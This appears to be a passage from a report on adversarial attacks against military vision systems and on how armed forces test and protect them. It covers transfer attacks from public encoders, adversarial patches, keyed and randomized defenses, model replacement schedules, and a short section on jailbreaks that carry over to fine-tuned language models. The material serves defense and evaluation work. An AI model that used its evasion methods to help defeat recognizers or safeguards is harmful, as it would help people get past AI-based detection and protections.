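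Bai, Tian and colleagues tested this in *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) on classifiers that label overhead images by land use. Using 5,000 ordinary photographs and no overhead images, they computed patterns that push some of the public encoder's internal values far above normal. The patterns changed each pixel value by up to 16 levels out of 255. Across two datasets, four fine-tuned models lost between 62 and 84 points of accuracy.

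They also tried patterns from the wrong encoder. The table shows the results on one dataset for a model built on ResNet50, a common public network.

| Encoder the attacker used | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 94.5 percent |
| ResNet50, the right one | 14.4 percent |
| ResNet18, a smaller relative | 39.0 percent |
| VGG19, a different design | 61.0 percent |
| VGG11, a different design | 64.2 percent |

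The attacker therefore gained 25 to 50 points by guessing the right encoder. But Bai and colleagues retrained only the last layers of each model, so the encoder stayed identical to the attacker's copy.

### When the fine-tuning data are secret

*Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on programs that judge whether a picture is AI-generated. One program used the encoder from CLIP, a public model that links pictures with text. The attacker knew the encoder and trained a substitute for the head, the part that classifies the encoder's output. Keeping the training images secret protected this program less than keeping the encoder secret would have.

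| What the attacker had | Success against the CLIP-based program |
|---|---|
| Right encoder, same training data and image processing | 100 percent |
| Right encoder, 200 of the training images, processing unknown | 96 percent |
| Right encoder, different training data | 85 percent |
| Right encoder, different training data, processing unknown | 70 percent |
| Wrong encoder (Swin) | About 56 percent |
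| Wrong encoder (DINOv2) | 31 percent |

"Processing" here means the random crops, blurs and color changes that developers apply to training images. Hiding the data and the processing lowered the attacker's score by 30 points, while guessing the wrong encoder lowered it by 44 or 69. But an enemy can try the popular encoders one by one on their own computers, whereas they can't guess a private collection of images.

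Retraining the whole network should help, but experimental results differ on how much. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, fine-tuned 352 models from 21 public starting points and made about 20,000 comparisons. When the developer had retrained all the weights, attacks prepared on a fine-tuned surrogate became much less effective. Attacks computed directly on the public encoder generally lost less of their effectiveness. In one test, an attacker with only the encoder's weights did at least as well as one who knew every detail of the fine-tuning but not the final weights.

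Arakelyan and colleagues also say that their encoder attack beats a strong query attack, but they allowed the query attack only ten tries per image. The same method needed 63 tries on average in tests by Eykholt and colleagues. The ten-try limit represents an enemy under a drone, who gets few answers from the model, better than an enemy with a captured copy.

In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) pursued the harder goal of making a model give one particular wrong label. When the attacker's images came from a different dataset than the developer's, the average success rate ranged from 61 to 99 percent. After the developer retrained the encoder too, the attack still succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on five of six models and 84 percent on the sixth.

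Lei and colleagues explain that fine-tuning barely changed the encoders. That may be because the two tasks were so similar. They trained the encoders on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned them on STL-10, another set of everyday pictures that shares nine of its ten categories with CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on infrared images of tanks could change an encoder much more, and a program office would have to measure the effect on its own model.

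These attacks altered whole images digitally. Research on robots comes somewhat closer to a physical attack because it uses a patch in the camera's view. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch designed on OpenVLA-7B, a public model that controls robot arms, cut a fine-tuned version's success at simulated tasks from 98.25 to 5.75 percent. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) made effective patches using only the encoder's weights. They countered the patches by retraining the encoder until its output for a patched image resembled its output for the clean one. A robot arm's camera is close to the patch, so neither result shows that a patch would work from a drone's altitude.

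### General-purpose models

Armed forces also use language models, mostly to search and summarize documents. Some developers publish their models' weights. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company couldn't take back copies people had already downloaded.

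Days later, Meta opened Llama to US defense agencies and contractors, and Scale AI announced Defense Llama, based on Llama 3. In 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese arms maker Norinco had shown an autonomous military vehicle that used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights. Models with published weights appeal to armed forces partly because they can run on a closed network, where the supplier can't see what users ask.

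The drawback is that an enemy can study the same weights privately for as long as they like. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several public language models. Jailbreaks prepared on the model a version was fine-tuned from consistently worked better against that version than jailbreaks prepared on an unrelated model. A military enemy would more likely use prompt injection, which the paper did not test.

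Outsiders can use other models only through an interface. One is Google's Gemini, which the US Department of Defense offered to its staff in December 2025 on a service called GenAI.mil. An enemy can pay for the commercial version and try inputs on it, but can't calculate gradients, and Google can record the queries and close the account. The military version may also have different instructions and filters, but an enemy can still use the commercial version as a surrogate for developing attacks.

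### The trade in battlefield footage

Pictures of real weapons in combat used to be scarce, but both sides in Ukraine now supply them to developers. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reports that Ukraine agreed on August 24, 2026, to make Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform with millions of battlefield images. The images come from ordinary and infrared cameras and show tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. Ukraine's Defense Ministry says systems trained on this data help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time.

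*Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that up to 12 British companies can train models on the frames, but the data stay inside Ukraine's protected system. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) also describes the arrangement.

In June 2026, a far larger collection, more than 500,000 hours of drone footage, went into a training dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users, according to *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026). *Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI with it. Russia's Defense Ministry has its own platform for drone developers, and more than 40 organizations have joined it, according to *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military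 AI* (2026), from the state-owned outlet Sputnik.

Every new user makes the data harder to keep secret, as Kerckhoffs warned about codebooks. Ukraine's locked platform reduces the risk that someone copies the images, but companies presumably take the trained models off it. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that reconstructed recognizable faces from a facial recognition model, so someone who has a model can learn something about its training images.

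Russia may not need to steal Ukraine's footage. It can photograph its own tanks, and its drones film the same fields in the same weather. A surrogate model trained on those images would probably resemble a Ukrainian recognizer more closely than one trained on public photographs would.

### What the enemy still doesn't have

Practitioners reply that an enemy with all these public parts still lacks the finished system. The developer has changed the weights by training the model on private images, and engineers often round the weights so that the model fits on a small computer, which changes it slightly again.

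The rules around the model, such as how sensor results are combined, can matter even more. Suppose a painted pattern hides a truck from a camera on 60 percent of passes, a net hides it from radar on 20 percent, and the two are independent. If either sensor can raise an alert, the truck escapes only when both miss it, on 12 percent of passes (0.6 × 0.2). If both sensors must agree, the truck escapes when either misses it, on 68 percent of passes (1 − 0.4 × 0.8). An enemy who doesn't know the rule can't tell which figure applies. The first rule detects hidden trucks more often but produces more false alarms.

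Practitioners also point out that more people have tested public parts, which helps a buyer choose among them. In tests by Musso and colleagues, even an attacker with full knowledge fooled the program built on DINOv2 only 62 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for those built on CLIP and Swin. But popularity also attracts saboteurs. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Smith and Ingram note that others turned up a year later, and they advise buyers to check digital signatures and test downloaded models on an isolated computer.

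### What a buyer can keep secret

The table gives a reasonable starting assumption for each part of a drone's vision system.

| Part | Assumption | Cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer, camera and lens | Known after the first loss | High, because custom parts are expensive and wreckage reveals them |
| Autopilot | Known | High, because a new one needs years of testing |
| Detector family and public encoder | Known | Moderate, if the buyer trains a private encoder |
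| Public training images | Known | Secrecy is impossible |
| Private training images | Secret while few people hold them | Rises with each partner |
| Final weights | Secret until the enemy recovers or steals a copy | Low on a guarded server, high on an expendable drone |
| Alert thresholds and rules for combining sensors | Secret, with the same exception | Low, because few people need them |

A state could train a private encoder the size of ResNet50 within days, but it would still share weaknesses with public encoders if engineers trained it on the usual public photographs. In the overhead-image tests, patterns from VGG11, a differently designed network trained on the same photographs, still lowered the ResNet50 model's score by 30 points. For more protection, the state would also need a large private collection of images for the first stage of training, and few programs have one.

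## Secrets that can be replaced after a leak

If an enemy captures equipment that uses a good cipher, the owner can restore secrecy by issuing a new key. Engineers have tried to build recognizers with a similarly replaceable secret, and armed forces have long held back some radar behavior until a war begins. The table shows what each method keeps secret and what an enemy who can read the files on one captured drone would learn.

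| Method | What is secret | How the owner changes it | What one captured drone gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare models | The weights in use | Fields another model from storage | The current model, but not the spares |
| Keyed images | A key that scrambles each image | Retrains the model with a new key | The key and the model |
| Random choice | Which model handles the next image | Draws again for every image | All the models, but not the future draws |
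| Fast retraining | The newest weights | Trains and sends out an update | The model in use until the next update |
| War reserve modes | Behavior that nobody outside has seen | Switches to another mode, if there is one | The mode, if the drone carries it |

### A shelf of spare models

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the first method. The developer splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each and fields one of them. If the developer has credible evidence of a theft, it discards that model and fields the next, so the enemy holds the weights of a model that is no longer in use.

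This plan lowers each model's accuracy under attack because each one learns from fewer images. In RAND's knowledge experiment, the model trained on all the data kept 18 percent accuracy against an uninformed attacker and 8 percent against one with its weights. Three models each trained on a third of the data kept 10 to 12 percent against the uninformed attacker. Switching to a spare after a theft would therefore give the owner 2 to 4 points more accuracy than continuing to use a stolen model trained on all the data. Until the theft, the owner would have 6 to 8 points less accuracy than with that model.

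Suppose *p* is the chance that the enemy has the current weights. The model trained on everything averages 18 − 10*p* percent under attack. If a fresh spare averages 11 percent under attack, keeping a shelf of spares is better only when *p* is above 0.7, even if the owner notices every theft. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend the method only when a white-box attack is very likely.

The same experiment suggests that a better shelf would hold models with different architectures, each trained on all the data. An attacker with the training data but the wrong architecture left the full model with 16 percent. An enemy holding a stolen model would be in a roughly similar position if the owner replaced it with another from this shelf. RAND did not test such a shelf.

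*Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes how to produce spare models automatically. The software copies a model, changes the copies' weights at random and retrains them. If it retrains every copy on the original data, they end up too similar to the original model. Larger random changes make the copies more different but tend to make them less accurate.

### Scrambling images with a key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applies Kerckhoffs's principle to image classifiers. It assumes that the attacker knows the system's architecture and training data and can see its output, but does not know the secret key used to alter each image before classification. The developer trains the network on images altered with the same key.

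Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version that shuffled an image's pixels. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But the model's accuracy also fell by 20 percent, because its network relies on patterns among neighboring pixels and shuffling separates those pixels.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) reduced this loss of accuracy in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*. They divided each image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranged the 48 color values in every block in the same secret order. The blocks stayed in place, so the network could still detect an object's shape. It classified 91.84 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.45 percent for an unprotected network. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, accuracy dropped to 76.22 percent.

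The 48 values have about 10⁶¹ possible orders, more than the number of 128-bit cipher keys. An attacker who had the weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key fooled the protected network on 3.3 percent of the test images, while the same attack fooled the unprotected network every time.

Two years later, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) described an attack that broke the block-shuffling defense without finding the key. The attacker, who has the classifier's weights, puts a small new network in front of the classifier and trains only that network until ordinary images produce the right labels. The new network does the same job as the secret shuffle without copying it, and the attacker can calculate gradients through both networks. The defense's accuracy under attack fell to zero. The number of possible keys was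 a poor measure of how hard the defense was to break, as it is for a substitution cipher.

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defense called LINAC. It fits a tiny neural network to each image and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier in place of the image's colors. The key is a 64-bit number that determines the tiny network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the pixels. LINAC classified 93.08 percent of ordinary images correctly, and 35.32 percent when the images were altered by an attacker who had the classifier's weights but not the key.

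In one test, they trained ten more LINAC models with other keys and used them to prepare attacks on the original model, much as an enemy would use a drone captured before a change of key. The original model still classified about 76 percent of the images correctly, so most of the attacks failed.

But the enemy could have done better without capturing a drone. An attack prepared on a single robustly trained model, without any key, reduced LINAC's accuracy to 44 percent. LINAC classified only 37 percent of images correctly under every attack from a set of 23 models. Changing the key made the leaked copy much less useful but did not remove weaknesses that an outsider could find.

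LINAC also takes about as much computation per image as running a large classifier, which could be too much for a small drone. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) advises developers to keep the key on a secure server, but a drone that works without a radio link would have to carry the key because it can't send its images to a server to be scrambled. Its owner would have to protect the key with the same anti-tamper measures that protect the weights.

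*Sitatapatra* (2019) has the more modest goal of stopping one captured unit from exposing the others, and it builds a different key into each network to do this. Someone with a unit can still find attacks on it by watching its inputs and outputs, but those attacks are not supposed to work on a unit with another key. According to the paper, individual keys are impractical for mass-market devices that cost a few dollars. A drone that costs thousands might justify a separate key for each production batch. With 20 batches of equal size, one capture would expose 5 percent of the drones, much as NSA's regional codebooks limited the loss from one lost book. However, the developer would have to test 20 models instead of one.

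Researchers are still developing keyed defenses. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that adaptive attacks can get around an earlier version of its defense and uses several keys at once. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) addresses query attacks such as Square, which earlier keyed defenses don't resist. An enemy with a captured drone that still works could run such an attack without learning the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes an adversarial-example detector that relies on a fixed string of secret bits. In its tests, the attacker knows everything except the string and prepares attacks that allow for many possible strings.

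### Choosing a model at random

A random draw made for each image is the only secret discussed here that an enemy can't steal in advance, and Carlini and colleagues accept it as a legitimate secret. The enemy can still learn which models the system chooses among. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that an earlier scheme chose among only three to six models, so an attacker who knew them might find one image that fooled them all. The paper proposes generating new models locally instead and using several together.

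Random choice also makes a defense hard to test. In 2020, researchers reported that choosing at random between two specially trained models raised accuracy under attack by about 15 points over a single robustly trained model. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the gain came from a weakness in the test. The standard attack followed the average of the two models' gradients. If fooling one model takes a step to the left and fooling the other takes a step to the right, the steps cancel out and the attack fools neither. Their attack instead took the models one at a time and kept each change that did not raise the pair's overall accuracy. Against this attack, the random pair did worse than the single model.

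In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) removed the randomness from three defenses and found that they resisted attacks about as well in most cases. One of them, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image and then uses an image generator to clean it up. Most of its protection came from the cleaning. DiffPure kept 88 percent accuracy under attack with random noise, 67 percent with the same noise every time, and 83 percent with two alternating noise patterns. With three patterns, it did as well as the random version.

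They also point out that randomness helps an attacker who can keep submitting the same altered image. If a random classifier labels the image correctly with probability *p*, it does so *N* times in a row with probability *pᴺ*. At *p* = 0.8, ten tries give the attacker an 89 percent chance of at least one error, whereas a classifier without randomness gives the same answer all ten times.

The same arithmetic favors the defender when an enemy wants to hide a truck, because the truck has to escape every look. Suppose a painted pattern fools 80 percent of the models in a large pool. A drone that always uses the same model from the pool has an 80 percent chance of missing the truck on every look, as long as the view stays the same. A drone that randomly draws a new model for each of ten looks has only an 11 percent chance of missing it every time. Random choice is therefore more useful for surveillance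 than for an air defense system that a decoy needs to fool only once. The benefit disappears if the enemy captures the pool and finds a pattern that fools every model in it.

An attacker who can see a model's scores can average out the randomness in them. Averaging 100 answers cuts random noise to a tenth. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains that averaging does not reduce a constant bias, and proposes a defense that biases the scores in a fixed way.

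A defense can also combine several models without relying on any secret, so there is nothing to replace after a leak. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combined nine classifiers, eight of them trained on attacked images, and tested the combination against an attacker who knew all nine fully. It was more accurate under attack than earlier defenses of the same type, and still classified over 90 percent of ordinary images correctly.

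### Retraining after an attack

Zhang and colleagues compare military AI to the radars and jammers of the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment. The advantage went to the side that was faster at noticing its equipment had been defeated, withdrawing it and fielding something new. They estimate that engineers would need days to weeks to develop a response to an attack on an AI system. Sending out the new software would take hours, but training people in new tactics would take weeks.

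How long it takes to notice the attack depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often someone checks the results by hand. Once engineers have an example of the attack, Zhang and colleagues say, it is often trivial to train the model to handle it, as RAND did with the radar reflectors. But this fixes only the weakness the enemy has already used, and an enemy who has a copy of the updated model can look for another.

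The U.S. Air Force's *Electronic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (1994), an instruction on updating jammers and radar warning receivers, shows how much organization rapid updates take. Intelligence staff have to confirm that an enemy signal has changed, engineers write and test new software, and a major command approves it before units load it. The instruction requires a worldwide exercise, SERENE BYTE, at least once a year, in which participants record how long each important step takes. A program office could run a similar exercise for a recognizer by secretly putting an unfamiliar camouflage pattern on a test range and measuring how long the whole organization takes to notice and respond.

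### How much regular replacement could help

An owner who can't count on noticing a leak can replace the model on a schedule. Suppose that leaks occur at random at an average rate of *L* per year and that the owner replaces the model everywhere every *T* years. At time *t* after a replacement, the chance that the current model has leaked is 1 − exp(−*Lt*). Averaging this from 0 to *T* gives the share of time during which the enemy has the model in use:

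exposed share = 1 − (1 − exp(−*LT*)) / (*LT*)

The results below are illustrative, since nobody has published real leak rates for military models.

| Average leak rate | Replaced yearly | Replaced every three months | Replaced monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 37 percent | 12 percent | 4 percent |
| One a month | 92 percent | 68 percent | 37 percent |
| One a week | 98 percent | 92 percent | 77 percent |

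The first row might suit a model on a guarded server, and the last row might suit one on an expendable drone that regularly comes down with the model still readable. Even if the drone's model were replaced every month, the current version would be exposed most of the time.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the enemy can use a leaked model immediately. Suppose the enemy needs a month to recover a model from a wreck and build a working countermeasure. With one leak a year and replacement every three months, the exposed share then falls from 12 to about 5 percent. With monthly replacement it falls to zero, because the owner has always replaced the leaked model by the time the countermeasure is ready.

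Other assumptions make the formula too optimistic. It treats leaks as unrelated, but a spy on the developer's staff might hand over every new version as it comes out, as Walker did with the Navy's keys. It also assumes that every unit gets the new model at once and that the new model works as well as the old one, but the developer needs time to check its performance.

Attacks prepared on the old model often still work on the new one, contrary to the formula's most important assumption. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting* (2025), attacks prepared on a VGG19 network cut the accuracy of an undefended ResNet18 from 94.83 to 16.91 percent, even though the two networks have different designs. A weaker attack reduced accuracy to 53.46 percent. Adversarial patches against object detectors have carried over well between versions of YOLO, but much less well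 from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. A developer who replaces one version of YOLO with the next may gain very little protection.

RAND's figures show how much it matters whether a leaked model helps an enemy attack its replacement. With one leak a year and a new model every three months, accuracy under attack would average about 17 percent if each replacement restored it to the 18 percent RAND found against an uninformed attacker. But accuracy was 10 percent against RAND's attacker who had the training data and architecture but not the weights. If a replacement of the same design does no better against an enemy who has its predecessor, the average is just under 10 percent, compared with 8 percent if the model is never replaced.

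Before relying on replacement, a program office can test whether a leak of the old model would help an enemy attack the new one. It can prepare attacks with full knowledge of the old model, try them on the new one, and compare the damage with that from attacks prepared on public models. If the old model's attacks do no more damage, the leak gives the enemy no advantage over using public models.

### War reserve modes

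War reserve modes are frequencies, signal patterns or other settings that an armed force doesn't use in peacetime, so that an enemy can't record them and prepare a response. American doctrine on electronic warfare, *JP 3-13.1*, calls them wartime reserve modes. By 1987 the US military had a plan for putting them into practice, and by 1990 it had a policy on them. The Air Force instruction cites both.

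A case from the Second World War shows how long an unfamiliar sensor can keep its advantage. Balloons to Drones' *#1944Revisited* reports that when US Marines landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942, they found a Japanese early warning radar unknown to the US Navy. The Navy's laboratory quickly designed receivers to detect such radars, but crews installed them on aircraft haphazardly. The Navy needed two years of trial and error to realize that the work required specially equipped planes. Japan was operating the radar openly, so it was not a reserve mode. An air force that can update its equipment by software should also catch up much sooner now.

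A reserve mode is harder to replace than a key. Once its owner uses it, enemy receivers can record it, and the owner needs another mode. An enemy can also learn about it before it is used. The U.S. Air Force told its intelligence center to predict other countries' reserve modes, and an enemy can do the same. A radar's antenna and transmitter limit the frequencies it can use, so an analyst with good photographs or a captured radar can rule out many possibilities. A spy with access to test results, as Tolkachev had, could reveal the mode itself.

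Secrecy also limits practice and testing. Crews who can't transmit in a reserve mode outdoors have to learn it in simulators, and testers get fewer chances to see how it behaves in rain, near other radars or against real aircraft. If a mode works in all of 30 trials, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 10 percent. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they need about 300 trials without a failure.

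The equivalent for a drone would be a finished recognizer that its owner doesn't load onto any aircraft until a major offensive. The enemy couldn't recover it from earlier wrecks, but could once the first drones carrying it came down. Testing would be easier than for a radar, because a camera emits no signal that could reveal the new model. The developer could run it on video from drones already in service and compare its results with the current model's.

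Operators would still have little experience of when to trust the reserve model. If it is better than the one in service, holding it back means that drones currently miss targets they would have found with it.

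## How armed forces choose the adversary they test against

Before testing a weapon, testers have to decide how capable the simulated enemy will be. Academic researchers often choose an attacker who knows everything about the system. Armed forces usually start with what their intelligence agencies believe a particular country can do, an approach known as threat-representative testing. It began with missiles, radars and jammers, and armed forces now also apply it to AI.

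### From an intelligence assessment to a test result

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the main American rules for testing weapons under realistic conditions, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024) adds detail on enemy attacks. For a drone that finds trucks, the process would work roughly like this:

1. Intelligence analysts assess what a likely enemy could do to the drone during its years of service. For the largest programs, the Defense Intelligence Agency validates the assessment, which means checking it against the available intelligence. It might credit the enemy with heat-hiding nets, inflatable dummy trucks and jammers.
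2. A test team, which must include an intelligence representative, decides which of these threats could make the mission fail and plans how to reproduce them. If analysts lack details about a specific threat, the team should consider the broader family it belongs to.
3. A red team plays the enemy while ordinary troops fly the drone. It puts nets over real trucks, sets out dummies and jams the radio. If the team can't get the enemy's own equipment, it uses stand-ins that experts have accepted as similar enough.
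4. The service's test agency analyzes the results and reports how well the drone performed. It also has to report where the test differed from the plan, including any differences in the threats.

For programs on a special oversight list, a separate operational test office in the Pentagon must approve the plan before testing starts, and it analyzes the results itself.

Testers might report that the drone finds 80 percent of trucks under the enemy's current nets. That result wouldn't show how the drone would do against an enemy who had its weights, unless the test was based on an intelligence assessment that the enemy had them.

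### What the American rules require for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires tests of how well AI and autonomous systems survive attack to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Interrogation means querying the system, and evasion includes hiding a truck from it with an adversarial patch. The requirement doesn't specify how much the attacker knows, so a red team could test evasion with a pattern from an old research paper or with one calculated from the system's weights.

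The manual's glossary is also imprecise. It defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, which is an ordinary use of AI. Security researchers use the word to mean querying a model in order to copy it or recover its training data.

Still, the rules give testers most of what they would need for a white-box attack. Program managers must provide the training data and technical specifications, and test organizations help write contracts that give them access to the model's architecture and weights. Manual 5000.99 also provides for cooperative tests, in which testers look for weaknesses openly and under conditions agreed with the system's owner. A full-knowledge attack suits these tests because nobody has to argue that a real enemy could carry it out.

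Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, the usual way to train a target recognizer. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't apply to a language model that summarizes intelligence reports or to a drone that learned to maneuver by trial and error.

The department's Chief Digital and AI Office issues more detailed guidance on methods. Its framework has separate tests for the model alone, the model inside the larger system, the people who use it, and the whole system in operation. A patch that defeats the model alone may fail in a later test because a radar or an analyst detects the truck.

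The Department of Defense's non-binding *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that adversarial examples can easily deceive machine learning components and that testers have few proven techniques for finding such weaknesses. It also warns that companies may refuse to share important data with government testers, claiming that the data are proprietary. A program office that does not secure access to the weights in the contract may be unable to run a white-box test.

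The 2024 rules still appear to be in force. In June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no replacement for Instruction 5000.98. A later instruction from the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, still applies both that instruction and Manual 5000.99. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

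### Cuts at the operational test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganization of the operational test office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the change by citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work there. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that the office went from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and lost its contractor support within seven days.

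GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery, to 45 positions by January 2026. The cyber assessment group fell from 10 positions to 5 and then rose to 9. The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO notes that several factors contributed. GAO also found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E says it continued to ensure adequate testing.

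In February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing path (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). A program that isn't on the list still has to test its weapon, but it doesn't need the office's approval for its choice of enemy. If the program's team assumes that nobody will recover the drone's weights, there may be no independent reviewer to question that assumption.

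### Why the method suits missiles better than models

Analysts can watch trials of an existing enemy missile, estimate its range and describe it to a red team, which can then use the same stand-in against many different aircraft. An adaptive attack, however, has to fit the particular model it is meant to beat. An intelligence agency might learn that an enemy has good machine learning engineers and several crashed drones, but it can't tell the red team what attack those engineers would design. The red team has to design its own, so the test result depends on the team's skill as well as the enemy's.

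Analysts also have very little evidence to work with, and no attack built from recovered weights is publicly known. The guidebook points out that adversaries conceal their plans and capabilities and deliberately mislead American observers, and that "intelligence data are inherently uncertain".

The rules are meant to keep assessments from falling behind. Instruction 5000.98 directs program managers to focus on emerging and projected threats, and Manual 5000.99 requires testers to represent the enemy's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". But the word "validated" limits even the most dangerous case to what intelligence agencies have accepted. For example, a test based on what German cryptologists believed about Enigma would have left out the British bombes.

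An assessment can also be accurate on the day of the test but wrong soon afterward. Analysts can correctly report before a new drone's first mission that the enemy has never recovered one, but Ukrainian investigators were reading the AI-guided Molniya's code within months of its first test flights. Manual 5000.99 calls for new evaluations as threats change, but someone has to notice the change and fund another test.

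### The case for a realistic enemy

Flights, test ranges and skilled red teams are limited, so testing against unlikely threats leaves fewer trials for likely ones. Suppose a team has 100 test flights for a drone and divides them equally among ten threats. If one threat defeats the drone 10 percent of the time, the team has a 35 percent chance of seeing no failure in the ten flights against it. With 50 flights against that threat, the chance falls to about half a percent.

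Testers also use intelligence to focus on methods that an enemy actually uses. Russia's known defenses against the Hornet, for example, include jammers but no printed patterns. A team that spent all its time calculating such patterns could miss a failure caused by ordinary jamming.

Finally, a test against an impossible enemy can lead a program office to reject a useful weapon. For example, a recognizer might find 85 percent of trucks under known camouflage but only 20 percent when the enemy has its weights, while human analysts working without it find 50 percent in either case. If *q* is the chance that the enemy has the weights and can use them, the recognizer finds 85 − 65*q* percent on average and outperforms the analysts as long as *q* is below about 54 percent. If every recognizer had to beat the analysts against an enemy with its weights, the office would reject this one even if *q*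 were close to zero.

This is a good argument against using the white-box score as a pass mark, but a weaker one against measuring the score, since the program office needs the 20 percent figure to make the calculation.

### Cybersecurity tests that assume the enemy is already inside

Cybersecurity testers are also uncertain about what an enemy knows, and they often deal with this by giving the red team access at the start. If the team spends the first three weeks of a four-week test trying to steal a password, it has only one week to find out what an intruder could do with it.

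Manual 5000.99 requires cyber tests to begin from each of three conditions, unless one doesn't apply to the system: the attacker has no access, has virtual access (such as a working login) without being near the equipment, or has both physical and virtual access. Analysts don't first have to show that a particular country has stolen a login.

The list leaves out an attacker who has physical access but no login, such as an enemy who has recovered a locked drone. This is probably the most important case for an expendable weapon with AI on board.

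Testers can also use a white card, which simulates an event that would be too expensive or impractical to carry out. In a test of a recognizer, the referee could announce that the enemy recovered a drone last month and give the red team the recognizer's weights, which would save the team weeks of extracting them from a chip. Testers must report every white card and how it affected the results, so that readers can tell what the red team achieved from what the referee gave it.

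A cyber test of this kind also measures how quickly defenders notice an intruder and restore the system. For a recognizer, testers could measure how long its owner takes to notice that it is failing to recognize trucks and to send out a new model. Manual 5000.99 already has testers of electronic warfare equipment evaluate how well the owner can update and distribute the signatures that the equipment uses to identify enemy signals.

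### Research on testing military AI

In 2023 a National Academies committee examined whether the Air Force's test center could test AI under operational conditions and against realistic threats. It found that the Air Force was in the early stages of adopting modern AI and recommended putting a senior leader in charge of AI testing.

By then DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had started a program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). Its public results include Armory, software for running repeatable attacks on defended models, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The program also produced a collection of deliberately flawed defenses for testers to practice on. These tools make competent white-box tests easier to run, but APRICOT's photographs were taken at street level rather than from a drone.

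A newer DARPA program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), comes closer to a military test. The program, which DARPA announced in 2025, is meant to build a red team that would attack the AI in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results from it. Measurements of what a skilled team can do to a real vehicle's AI would help make up for missing intelligence about enemy attacks.

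### A test at several levels of knowledge

A program office can test a system against more than one assumed enemy. In a graded test, the red team attacks the system several times, knowing more about it each time, and intelligence analysts separately judge which of these levels of knowledge a real enemy has reached. The analysts' uncertainty then affects how commanders use the results, but not which attacks the testers try.

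A fair comparison should change only the attacker's knowledge. For example, the red team might always get the same amount of printed fabric to hide a truck, and the same number of days and the same computers to prepare. At each level of knowledge, it should use everything it knows to design an attack specifically for the system. Testers should also try plain fabric of the same size as a baseline.

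The system's score should never rise as the attacker learns more. Suppose a recognizer finds 40 percent of trucks when the attacker has only public models, but 50 percent when the attacker has the recognizer's weights. The red team has used the weights poorly. The testers should report at most 40 percent at both levels and ask the team to try again.

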